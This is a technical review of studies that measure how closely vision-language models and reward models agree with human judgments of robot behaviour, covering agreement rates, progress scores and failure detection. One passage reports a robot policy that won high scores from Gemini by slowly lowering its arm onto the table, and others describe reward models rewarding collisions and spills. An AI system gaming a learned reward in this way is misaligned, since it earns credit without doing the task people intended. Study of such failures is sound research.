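A model can replace a human teacher only if the two usually prefer the same behaviour. Two 2026 studies that measured this got very different results. In *R2S-Eval*, small open VLMs chose the same robot video as the majority of three annotators on 83% of pairs in one set of tasks and about 91% in another. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three reward models on real-robot rollouts. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs the same way as humans when the robot was picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% when it was using tools, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

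### How the two studies measured agreement

R2S-Eval used 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and seven tabletop tasks, such as putting a cup on a plate, in a simulator calibrated to match a real two-armed humanoid. For each set of tasks, three annotators watched 200 pairs of videos and chose the better attempt in each, with no option to call a tie. About a third of the pairs showed two successes, a third showed two failures, and a third showed one of each.

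The VLMs worked from their own written descriptions of the videos. These descriptions covered smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, the same four criteria the annotators received. The eight VLMs came from the 2025 Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

On LIBERO, the models agreed with the annotators' majority 82.9% of the time on average, ranging from 78% for the smallest Gemma 3 to 87% for the largest Qwen3-VL. On the calibrated tasks, agreement ranged from 88.5% to 93%. The paper reports an average of 91.9% for these tasks, but the eight rates it lists average 90.9%.

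Recognising which robot had succeeded does not fully explain how often the VLMs agreed with people. Only 67 of the 200 pairs had one success and one failure. A VLM that matched people on all 67 would still need to match them on about 99 of the other 133 (74%) to reach 83% overall.

Tian and colleagues took their rollouts from a testing network that Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *RoboArena*. Evaluators at seven universities arranged objects in front of a robot arm, wrote an instruction, and ran two policies without knowing which was which. They gave each rollout a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the policy they preferred and explained why. They then ran five other policies on the same task, so 612 comparisons produced 4,284 rollouts.

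Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks from this network, with two to six rollouts each. They ranked the rollouts by the evaluators' scores and left out ties. They added up each model's rewards over a rollout and checked whether the rollout with the higher human score also had the higher total. The models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GPT-5 (August 2025), which scored shuffled frames as in GVL.

### Correcting for chance

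Two judges who choose at random will still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. R2S-Eval showed each pair's videos in random order, so chance agreement was about 50%. An agreement rate of 83% therefore gives a kappa of (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.66.

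The same 83% agreement would mean less if the model and the person both usually chose the same side. Suppose every pair shows a new policy on the left and an old one on the right, and the model and the person each pick the new one 80% of the time. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, so 83% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.47.

People also disagree with each other. R2S-Eval's annotators were unanimous on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80% of the calibrated ones. When three annotators split two to one, one of the three possible pairings still agrees. On average, two annotators therefore agreed on about 86% of the LIBERO pairs (78.5% + 21.5%/3) and 87% of the calibrated ones.

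*OSCAR* (2026) adds a simpler test on RoboArena videos. GPT-5 was given 32 frames from each of 100 real-robot clips, half of them successes, and its success verdict matched the human label for 78 clips. The kappas below use a chance agreement of 50%.

| Judge | Compared with | Material | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open VLMs | Majority of three people | LIBERO pairs | 83% | 0.66 |
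| Eight open VLMs | Majority of three people | Calibrated pairs | 91% | 0.82 |
| One person | Another person | LIBERO pairs | 86% | 0.71 |
| One person | Another person | Calibrated pairs | 87% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Human success label | RoboArena clips | 78% | 0.56 |
| Three reward models | One evaluator's scores | RoboArena, pick and place | 72–77% | 0.44–0.54 |
| Three reward models | One evaluator's scores | RoboArena, tool use | 52–62% | 0.04–0.24 |

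On the calibrated pairs, the VLMs agreed with the majority more often than two people agreed with each other. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so this does not show that the VLMs are better judges than people. If the annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, a fourth person would match the majority about 91% of the time in both sets. By that estimate, the VLMs did as well as a person on the calibrated pairs but about eight percentage points worse on LIBERO.

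Experts can agree much less than this. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), eight researchers compared the visual quality of AI-generated robot videos, not how well the robot did its task. Their kappa was about 0.4, which is equivalent to 70% agreement if chance agreement is 50%.

### The gap between the two rollouts

Agreement depends heavily on how different the paired rollouts are. Suppose a person and a model value behaviour in exactly the same way but choose with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry formula. If the rewards of two rollouts differ by 1, each judge picks the better rollout 73% of the time, and the two agree on 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of pairs. If the rewards differ by 3, each picks the better one 95% of the time, and they agree on about 91%. The same two judges could therefore have an agreement rate close to either study's, depending on the pairs they saw.

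This may explain why R2S-Eval found higher agreement on the calibrated tasks. On those tasks, three of the six policies succeeded in 54% to 66% of real-robot attempts, and the other three in 2% to 7%. In some failed attempts, the robot only trembled in place, which is easy to tell apart from a near miss. The policies were more evenly matched on LIBERO, but the robots and tasks also differed.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, tested how visual differences between rollouts affect GPT-4o's choices. They sorted 200 pairs of rollouts from a simulated button-pressing task into 20 groups by how much the key frames differed, as measured by CLIP, and compared GPT-4o's choices with those of human experts. GPT-4o's accuracy generally rose with the visual difference. The groups averaged only ten pairs, so a single pair could move a group's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

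Two rollouts can look alike and still differ in quality. In one example from PRIMT, two robots failed to open a door and ended in similar positions. GPT-4o had no preference when given the images, but when given the recorded positions as text, it preferred the robot that had moved steadily towards the handle. In another example, one robot gripped the door on the hinge side, and GPT-4o identified the mistake from the images but not from the text.

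The difference in quality between paired behaviours also matters when comparing published agreement figures. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) reports 87.6% agreement with human rankings for a judge trained to evaluate AI-generated robot videos. The test used all 1,225 possible pairs of 50 videos, so it included easy comparisons between the best and worst videos as well as comparisons between videos of similar quality. A robot in training produces fewer of these easy pairs.

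### Harder tasks

Tian and colleagues found that accuracy fell as tasks became more complex. It was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and lowest for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. The robots, scoring method and reward models were the same for all tasks, so this is better evidence about the effect of difficulty than a comparison between separate studies.

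However, harder tasks can also produce smaller score gaps. Atreya and colleagues point out that a task that is very hard or very easy for both policies reveals little about which is better. If nearly every robot fails to wipe the board, an evaluator might give one attempt 5 points and another 10. Tian and colleagues' measure gives that pair the same weight as a pair with scores of 0 and 100. Comparing accuracy on pairs with similar score gaps would help separate the two explanations.

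The hardest categories also had few tasks. Pick-and-place made up 427 of the 723 tasks, compared with 47 for tool use and 30 for pouring. The standard error on tool-use accuracy is roughly 2 to 7 points, depending on how many rollouts each task had and how independent they were. The drop in accuracy from pick-and-place to tool use is probably real, but small differences between the three models on tool use may be due to chance.

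*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compared VLM judges with each other and found that they agreed closely on simple tasks but less on tasks involving fine positioning, contact, soft objects or stacking. This is agreement between models rather than with people, but it suggests that some tasks are harder to judge.

Difficulty cannot explain the whole difference in agreement between the two main studies. Most of R2S-Eval's calibrated tasks involved pick-and-place, yet agreement there was about 91%, compared with 72% to 77% for pick-and-place on RoboArena.

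### Who judged, and what they were asked

R2S-Eval used the majority view of three people, whereas each order in Tian and colleagues' study came from one evaluator's scores. When a single evaluator makes a mistake, a model that is right gets counted as wrong. If we again assume that mistakes are independent, comparing R2S-Eval's VLMs with a single annotator would lower their agreement by 4 or 5 points, which would explain part of the difference between the studies. RoboArena's scores don't show how often a second evaluator would have ordered the rollouts differently.

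The type of judgment also differed. R2S-Eval's VLMs compared two rollouts. In Tian and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored the frames of each rollout without seeing the other, and the researchers ranked the rollouts by their total scores. *TrustRoboReward* suggests that direct comparison agrees better with people. On 1,000 test items, its best 4-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.55 with human preferences when it compared rollouts and 0.42 when it scored them separately.

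Evaluators and models may also have scored different things. RoboArena's instructions define the human score as the furthest progress the robot made, so a robot that carries a cup to the plate and then knocks it over could still get a high score. Tian and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to lower its score for undesired or unsafe behaviour. If both followed their instructions, GPT-5's score could be lower than the evaluator's because GPT-5 had detected the accident and penalised it.

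The evaluators recorded their preferences separately, and these would be a better test than the progress scores of how models judge quality. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave two rollouts the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster or more confidently. Tian and colleagues' accuracy figures leave out these pairs because their scores are tied.

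### Matching a ranking is easier than matching each choice

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that people and a VLM ranked six robot policies in the same order. The researchers recreated 70 scenes from real robot videos in a simulator and collected 8,749 comparisons from paid online workers. The workers described what each robot did, then chose the better one or called a tie. To take part, they first had to judge at least eight of ten practice pairs correctly. The researchers selected practice pairs with clear differences but did not apply that criterion in the main study.

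The VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each frame a progress score rather than comparing pairs, and the researchers averaged the scores over the last 30% of each rollout. Gemini also received the positions of the objects and robot from the simulator, which made its scores match human scores more closely. In a real kitchen, a VLM would normally have only the video.

A model and people can rank policies identically yet disagree about many individual rollouts. Suppose people prefer policy A to policy B in 70% of comparisons, and a model matches their choice 75% of the time, whichever policy they prefer. The model prefers A in 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60% of comparisons, so it still ranks A first. This level of agreement may be enough for choosing between finished policies, but a robot in training learns from individual labels, including the wrong ones.

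Averaging also does not remove errors that consistently favour one kind of behaviour. In another set of scenes, Jangir and colleagues noticed that a policy called Octo got high scores from Gemini by slowly lowering its arm onto the table, where the target object happened to be in the way.

### Why models might reward bad behaviour

Tian and colleagues argue that such errors are common because reward models are trained on too little bad behaviour. People who collect demonstrations for robots usually want successes and throw failures away. Deliberately recording collisions or spills takes time and can damage equipment. A text model can produce thousands of bad answers for people to judge, but someone usually has to run a robot to find out what an action does.

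Each of the three models uses a different substitute for real failures. ReWiND learns from videos of successful attempts played backwards, which rarely look like a robot losing its grip. GPT-5 relies on general knowledge from its training. Robo-Dopamine learns from progress labels, which can keep rising as a robot approaches its goal, even if it does so carelessly or unsafely.

The paper gives two examples of the resulting mistakes. In one, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The robot hit the bowl with the lid, but all three models gave it high rewards. In the other, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it, and the rewards from GPT-5 and ReWiND kept rising during the spill.

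In these examples, models give too much reward to bad behaviour, but the accuracy figures do not measure how often this happens. A model can rank two rollouts wrongly by scoring the worse one too high or the better one too low. Measuring over-reward would require the false positive rate on rollouts that people rejected.

### Showing the model examples of failure

Tian and colleagues tested their explanation by adding failures to GPT-5's prompt. They used three versions:

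- **Descriptions:** A language model summarised the evaluators' comments on a task into a short list of common failures, such as gripping the right object but not letting go.
- **Descriptions and videos:** Each description came with frames from a real rollout that showed the failure.
- **Descriptions, videos and rewards:** The prompt also gave a reward for each moment of a bad rollout.

RoboArena has no moment-by-moment rewards, so GPT-5 supplied them. It scored a pair of rollouts ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The researchers kept the scores that matched the evaluator's preference between the two rollouts, and used those for the worse rollout as the example.

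Descriptions alone made little or no difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures tend to be obvious. For pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included rewards. When the robot dropped a wiper partway through one rollout, GPT-5 sharply lowered its scores at that moment only if it had already seen a scored failure.

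The results suggest that GPT-5 had trouble connecting a written description of a failure with what it looks like on camera. However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the results do not show that GPT-5 would recognise failures on a new task. Repeating the test with successful examples would have shown whether the examples had to contain bad behaviour or whether any scored example of the task would help.

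Robometer provides stronger evidence because its researchers changed the training data. In a simulated version of the earlier comparison, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained one version of the model on 1,709 successful demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations plus 1,929 failures. On tasks that neither version had seen, Kendall's τ rose from 0.74 to 0.92 with the failures included. If there are no ties, this means the share of pairs in the right order rose from 87% to 96%. The average difference in reward between successes and failures rose from 0.22 to 0.46. The test covered only success and failure in a simulator, so it does not show that the model learned to judge subtler faults as people would.

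### Objections to the need for bad data

Tian and colleagues discuss four objections, one of which is that VLMs have already seen many accidents on the internet. They reply that this material rarely shows robots and lacks human judgments of how bad each action was. Their experiment supports this, since descriptions did little to help GPT-5 and scored examples of robot failures helped more. But it does not show whether the stronger general models of late 2026 still need such examples.

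Another objection is that cameras miss important information, such as force and touch. Tian and colleagues answer that people can recognise bad behaviour without those signals. This is convincing for the spilled nuts, which anyone can see in the video, but less so for the RoboArena results, because the evaluators ran the robots themselves and could have noticed things the cameras missed.

A third suggestion is for researchers to have models estimate their own uncertainty instead of collecting more examples of failure. Tian and colleagues argue that if a model is trained only on good behaviour, researchers cannot check how often it mistakes bad behaviour for good. Systems that send doubtful cases to people have the same problem, because setting the threshold for sending a case requires examples of failure.

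The remaining alternative is to write exact rules that a program can check, such as "never touch the bowl". Tian and colleagues doubt that anyone can write enough of these rules to cover every situation a robot might meet, but they see rules and learned rewards as complementary. They also ask laboratories to keep and share data from failures in everyday testing, which would add examples of bad behaviour without anyone causing accidents on purpose.

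## How model progress scores compare with human progress judgments

A model can rank two rollouts the way people do and still give both the wrong scores. Suppose it gives 60% to a robot that has just grasped the cup and 65% to one that has brought it to the plate, while a person would say 30% and 90%. A policy trained on the model's scores would receive far too little reward for carrying the cup.

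### Testing scores against the clock

One common test of progress scores needs no human scores. A model scores the frames of a video in which an expert completes a task, and the researchers check whether later frames get higher scores. Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced this measure, value-order correlation, with GVL. For n frames without tied scores, it is

value-order correlation = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

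where d is the difference between a frame's position in time and its position when the frames are sorted by score. The result is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In this invented example, the robot drops the cup and picks it up again. The "clock" adds 20 points per frame regardless of what the pictures show.

| Frame | What the camera shows | Person's score | Clock's score |
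|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper is empty | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | The gripper holds the cup | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | The cup is near the plate | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | The cup has fallen on the table | 10 | 80 |
| 5 | The cup is in the air again | 50 | 100 |

The clock gets a perfect 1. The person's scores put the frames in positions 1, 3, 5, 2 and 4, so Σd² is 10 and the correlation is 0.5. On a video without mistakes, both would get 1. The measure also ignores the size of the scores, so a model that gave five frames of a completed task 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% would still get a 1.

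GVL shuffles the frames, which prevents the model from counting them, but a good result still shows only that the model can put the stages of a successful attempt in order. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests using only steady, successful demonstrations cannot separate real progress from elapsed time.

*OpenGVL* (2025) turned value-order correlation into a public benchmark. According to Lee and colleagues, it covers six tasks and 14 VLMs and includes only successful demonstrations. *OpenGVL* uses a single prompt and does not test how much the results depend on its wording. It also uses the scores to find faulty recordings in robot datasets. The measure suits that purpose better, because a low correlation on a supposedly expert demonstration is a good reason to look at the video.

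### Testing scores against labels that people checked

RoboRewardBench, the test set that Lee and colleagues built alongside their RoboReward models, includes failures and partial successes. It has 2,831 real-robot episodes from 14 types of robot, some filmed from outside and some from cameras on the robot. Models rate each one on RoboReward's 1-to-5 scale. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues reported results for 22 models, including these:

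| Model | Overall error (MAE) | Error on RoboArena episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The best error, 0.67, could mean that a model is one level off in two episodes out of three, or two levels off in one out of three. If the five levels were evenly spaced from 0 to 100%, this would be an average error of 17 percentage points. One level can matter a great deal, since a 4 means the robot missed a minor requirement and a 5 means it missed nothing. If all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have a lower error than the worst model's 1.61.

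The RoboArena column is the better test of agreement with people, because people scored those episodes themselves. For most of the other episodes, an automatic process proposed the score and a person only confirmed it. GPT-5 mini helped produce those scores, which may have given it an advantage. However, it also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, so any such advantage cannot fully explain its high rank.

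RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the episodes but has little influence on the overall ranking because the ranking averages the errors of many subsets. Gemini 3 Pro came fifth overall, but on RoboArena it did worse than Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model with an error of 0.929.

Rankings change just as sharply between the other subsets. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of household tasks and 1.37 on tabletop tasks with a two-armed PR2 robot. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of all 22 models on one Berkeley dataset, with an error of 0.40, but had an error of 1.39 on another. RoboReward-8B also had an error of 1.39 on a pair of xArm robots, and ranked eighth on a dataset of coffee, toast and dishwashing tasks. The subsets differ in robot, camera, scene and task all at once, so the results do not show which of these caused the errors. Still, a laboratory cannot assume that the model with the best overall score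 will be the most accurate on the laboratory's own robot.

### A judge trained on one kind of human score

Agreement can be much closer when researchers train a model on the scale that people used. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which generate video of what would happen if a robot carried out given actions. Three annotators independently rated each generated video from 0 to 3. A video got 2 or 3 if it ended with the same success or failure as the real robot, and 0 or 1 if it did not. The higher score in each pair went to the more realistic videos.

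The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these scores and on short written reasons for them. In July 2026, they reported that the model's scores matched the human scores exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and were within one level on 99.2%. The mean absolute error was 0.13.

The human scores varied little, which helps explain why that result looks far better than 0.67. The weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.73. This kappa and the size of the errors together imply that the scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.5. Many videos must therefore have had the same score, which makes exact matches easier. Also, the scale measures how well a generated video predicts reality rather than how much progress the robot makes, so a video that correctly shows a robot failing can get a 3. The result shows that a small VLM can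 learn a particular human scale, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's "60% done" would match a person's.

Agreement with the human scores also depended on which aspect of the videos Qwen3-VL models were prompted to judge. Across entries to a public competition, ratings of how well the robot followed the instruction had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, while ratings of physical interaction, such as contact and friction, had a correlation of −0.11.

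### When progress goes backwards

A useful progress score should fall when a robot loses progress, for example by dropping a cup. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboPulse, a test in which models label the second of two moments as progress or regression. It has 1,800 pairs of moments from 816 tasks.

To label them, annotators marked key moments in expert demonstrations and kept only the phases in which progress was steady. A program then spread progress evenly between the key moments and sorted the pairs by the size of the change. It measured a forward change as a share of the work still to be done:

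relative change = (progress after − progress before) / (1 − progress before)

Each gain is measured as a fraction of the progress remaining, so going from 80% to 90% counts as 0.5, while going from 10% to 20% counts as 0.11. Changes of up to a third are "small" and those above two-thirds are "large". Random guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Small changes | Large changes | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
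| Robo-Dopamine | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| GVL | 63% | 78% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 54% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 62% | 53% |

The general models could often recognise large changes but were close to chance on small ones. Robo-Dopamine had an advantage because some of the same researchers built both it and RoboPulse, and RoboPulse uses its method of measuring change. RoboPulse also contains no real accidents. Every phase in it moves steadily forward, so each "regression" is two moments shown in reverse order.

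The next version of the test, in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), added real setbacks. Annotators watched 700 complete rollouts and marked 2,244 intervals in which progress was rising or falling. Of the 155 falling intervals the researchers examined, 78% involved a problem with handling an object, such as dropping it, and the rest involved doing things in the wrong order. In August 2026, the researchers reported how many steps each judge identified correctly. The four general models at the bottom of this table scored every frame from 0 to 100.

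| Judge | Rising steps identified | Falling steps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 92% | 50% |
| Robometer | 86% | 54% |
| GVL | 78% | 47% |
| TOPReward | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 61% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 7% |

When the researchers showed the four general models two neighbouring frames and asked for the direction of change, the models still identified only 15% to 29% of falling steps. Overall accuracy would hide this weakness because the published figures imply that about four in five steps were rising. A model that always answered "rising" would therefore be right about 80% of the time. Robo-Dopamine's accuracy was 84%.

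The general models mostly failed to lower their scores when progress fell. Their scores stayed flat on roughly 70% to 80% of these steps and rose on about 8% to 20%, as calculated from the published precision and recall. A flat score does less harm than a rising one, but it would still let a robot in training keep the credit it had earned before the drop.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring method. The researchers averaged the specialised models' score changes over five frames, so a brief plateau could count as a rise or fall, depending on the frames before it. They did not average the changes for the four general models, whose flat scores counted as errors. GVL relies on prompting, as the general models do, but its changes were averaged, and it detected almost as many falling steps as Robo-Dopamine.

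Memory helps a model detect when a robot undoes a completed part of a task, because two neighbouring frames may not show the lost progress. In such cases, Robometer, which receives a sequence of frames, identified 90% of the steps where progress fell, while Robo-Dopamine, which compares pairs of states, identified 41%. Robo-Dopamine can still track a clear setback. In one rollout of a robot hanging mugs, its score fell almost to zero and then rose past its earlier peak as the robot recovered.

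### Deciding how far the score should fall

Labels that mark progress as rising or falling do not specify how much progress a robot loses when it drops something. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) set this amount with a formula in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Their October 2026 dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 recordings of a robot turning over parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the exact frames of mistakes such as drops and empty grasps. The robot made mistakes in 263 of the recordings but always recovered and finished the task.

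Each stage is worth a fixed share of the task, and progress normally rises in a straight line within it. During a mistake, the score falls by this amount per frame:

fall per frame = min(previous rise per frame, progress before the mistake / length of the mistake)

Suppose a stage takes the robot from 40% to 70% in 60 frames, a rise of 0.5 points per frame. After 20 frames, at 50%, the robot drops the bottle, and the mistake lasts 10 frames. The score falls to 45%, then climbs by 0.83 points per frame to reach 70% by frame 60. People marked when mistakes happened, but a formula set how much the score fell. A mistake twice as long would lower the score twice as much, even if the bottle landed in the same place.

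Wang, Niu and colleagues trained two specialised models on these scores, their own REMORA and an existing model, SARM. REMORA uses earlier frames and estimates several possible progress values at once. It then picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate instead of averaging them. If 20% and 80% were both likely, for example, the average would be 50%, which might match neither. On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for SARM. REMORA also followed the fall and recovery more closely in one example with a mistake, but SARM ordered the moments slightly better across the whole bottle test.

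These errors are much smaller than those on RoboRewardBench, but both models had trained on recordings of the same tasks, labelled with the same formula. Frames showing mistakes make up only about 3% of the labelled bottle frames, so a low average error is weak evidence that a model handles mistakes well. The researchers did not test any general VLMs.

### Whether people agree on partial progress

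The three approaches would score a dropped cup differently. Under RoboArena's furthest-point rule, a cup that falls just before the plate might still earn 60%. RoboReward's scale is based on the final state, which might earn only 10%. ReSTEP's formula would subtract a few points, depending on how long the mistake lasted. A model's "60%" can be right under one rule and wrong under another, so some of its measured error may come from the difference in scoring rules. Liu, Shen and colleagues chose to label only the direction of progress because they think completion percentages have no consistent correct answer across tasks.

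Even people who follow the same rule may choose different numbers. Rounding is part of the reason people can apply RoboReward's five levels more consistently than a continuous scale. Suppose two people's scores always differ by 10 points out of 100. If we sort the scores into five 20-point bands, the two scores for a rollout will fall in the same band about half the time and in adjacent bands otherwise. Exact agreement rises from none to about 50% of rollouts, but the average difference is still half a band, or 10 points.

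Clear definitions of each score can reduce disagreement between raters. Two people may disagree about whether a task is 80% or 90% complete when a cup is on the edge of a plate, but they can check whether the robot missed one minor requirement, which gives a score of 4, though they may still disagree about whether a requirement is minor.

But a coarse scale hides small changes. RoboReward got 20% of the RoboPulse pairs right, well below chance. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its five-level scale, which often gives two nearby moments the same score. Labels for rising and falling progress avoid both problems, but they don't test the size of a change, so a model can pass whether it deducts one point or fifty for a dropped cup.

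## What the models fail to see

Part of the error in a progress score comes from disagreement about what counts as progress. Success verdicts avoid most of that problem, but models still get many wrong because they misread physical facts, such as whether a closed gripper is holding the cup.

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (September 2026) tested success verdicts on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. They kept each source's labels, which often came from the person running the robot. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, as when a peg stops just short of its hole. In most of the others, someone had staged the mistake or altered a successful recording. The researchers watched about a quarter of the clips and replaced any whose labels were wrong or ambiguous.

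They tested 13 detectors, models that receive an instruction and a recording and answer whether the robot succeeded. Six were general VLMs, two were models trained for robot work, and five were specialised failure detectors, all of which scored below the general models they started from. Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025, did best, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. The results varied widely between sources, as these six show:

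| Source | Type of task | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Average of 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Tabletop tasks with staged mistakes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | Moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| RoboReward | Mixed real-robot tasks | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| RoboArena | Mixed tasks in several laboratories | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| RH20T | Mixed tasks with a person steering the robot | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
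| REASSEMBLE | Assembling and dismantling small parts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

### Movement and contact

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute this spread to the evidence each verdict needs. The best detectors are nearly perfect when an object's movement shows whether the task succeeded, but close to chance when success depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole. On REASSEMBLE, no detector scored above 0.60 in the main test. With 124 clips, the standard error is about 4 points, so even the best result was only a little better than chance. That score is not a firm ceiling, since Gemma reached 0.61 in a later run and 0.65 when the researchers blacked out the background.

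The explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on an informal look at the errors. The researchers did not label every clip by the evidence it required. RoboFAC doesn't fit the pattern well. Its failures are bad grasps and misplaced or badly turned objects, yet detectors did best on it. People staged those mistakes, which may have made them easier to see. REASSEMBLE differs from the other sources in more than contact, since its parts are small and a model may need to know how the assembly board works.

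Among the errors inspected, detectors usually flagged cases where the robot picked up the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but they tended to miss slipping grasps, empty grippers and objects released in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues measured some of these differences in their November 2026 benchmark. General VLMs were much more likely than usual to report a setback after the robot dropped something, but barely more likely after it put an object in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

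### Doubtful cases that become successes

FailBench uses Gemma's written reasoning to trace how some of the model's mistakes arose. Gemma often identified the doubtful point but still answered "success". In one clip, its reasoning considered whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the opening but reached no conclusion. In another, it counted a bolt as inserted after half a turn. When a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl, although the bowl was empty in every later frame.

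Such false positives are easiest to count in the one FailBench source that contains only failures, a set of 30 scripted household tasks. Gemini 3 Flash judged 18 of them successful in one run and 13 in a second.

Gemma's reasoning was longer when it answered wrongly (1,868 characters on average) than when it answered correctly (1,464). Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that more reasoning does not cure the bias. The figures show that Gemma was not simply rushing the difficult clips. However, difficult clips may produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so a proper test would require running the same clips with different limits on reasoning.

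Some models have the opposite bias, and two of the specialised detectors answered "failure" to almost everything. In *RUIBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged robot tasks from the last camera images. On 23 tasks whose outcome was visible in those images, it confirmed 95% of one AI agent's true completions and 99% of another's. On six tasks whose outcome was hard to see, such as playing a tune or identifying an acid, it rejected many true completions. Anyone using a model as a teacher therefore has to measure whether it tends to report success or failure when the evidence is poor.

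### Why voting helps so little

If detectors make different mistakes, a majority vote should correct many of them. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the overlap between two detectors' errors as

overlap = attempts both got wrong / attempts at least one got wrong

The average over all 78 pairs was 0.28, where 1 would mean identical errors. Yet a vote among the three best detectors cost about three times as much as using the best one alone and scored only 0.78, compared with 0.76. On the assembly clips, the vote scored 0.55.

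An overlap of 0.28 is more than chance would produce. If two detectors each make independent errors on 25% of attempts, both are wrong on 6.25% and at least one is wrong on 43.75%, which gives an overlap of 0.14. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma had an overlap of 0.27. Three independent detectors as accurate as the top three would all be wrong on roughly 45 of the 2,197 attempts. The actual top three were all wrong on 134, and no vote among them can correct those errors.

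### Cropping the picture

The fact that decides a verdict may occupy only a few dozen pixels, because the camera has to show the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore split the job in two:

1. A first model sees four frames and the instruction, and draws a box around the region that should settle the outcome.
2. A program crops the video to that box, leaving footage from moving cameras whole, and the detector judges the result with its usual prompt.

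With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose most, by 10.7 points, on simulated scenes where the important object was small, and fell by 4 to 5 points on two other sources.

The researchers then compared ways of showing the boxed region, with Gemini drawing the boxes and Gemma judging.

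| What Gemma saw | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full frame | 0.768 |
| Full frame with everything outside the box blacked out | 0.784 |
| Cropped region at its original size | 0.787 |
| Cropped region enlarged to the full frame size | 0.774 |

Most of the benefit came from blacking out the background, which adds no detail to the region that matters, so the gain seems to come mainly from removing distractions rather than from higher resolution. Enlarging the crop helped less, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, so the experiment does not show what a closer or sharper camera would do. Even with cropping, Gemini scored only 0.59 on the assembly clips, where it had to tell whether the parts fitted together.

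### Distance, depth and hidden objects

Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, tested how well models can pick the robot path that fits a description. Each of their 558 problems shows several possible paths through a simulated home, usually as lines of coloured dots. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose correctly on 71.4% of problems about moving around a room and 65.5% of those about moving an arm over a table. In the room problems, it did better on distance from objects (74.4%) than on the shape of the path (63.9%).

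The models often failed to pick out the shortest or longest path, which an ordinary program can calculate. Sometimes they chose a colour that was not in the picture. When the researchers replaced the dots with rows of small screenshots of the moving robot, accuracy was only slightly better than random choice. This is worrying because models that judge robots normally see frames without a drawn path. But the small pictures may partly explain the result, since accuracy also rose steadily with image size. The models in this March 2026 study were already old, and newer ones may do better.

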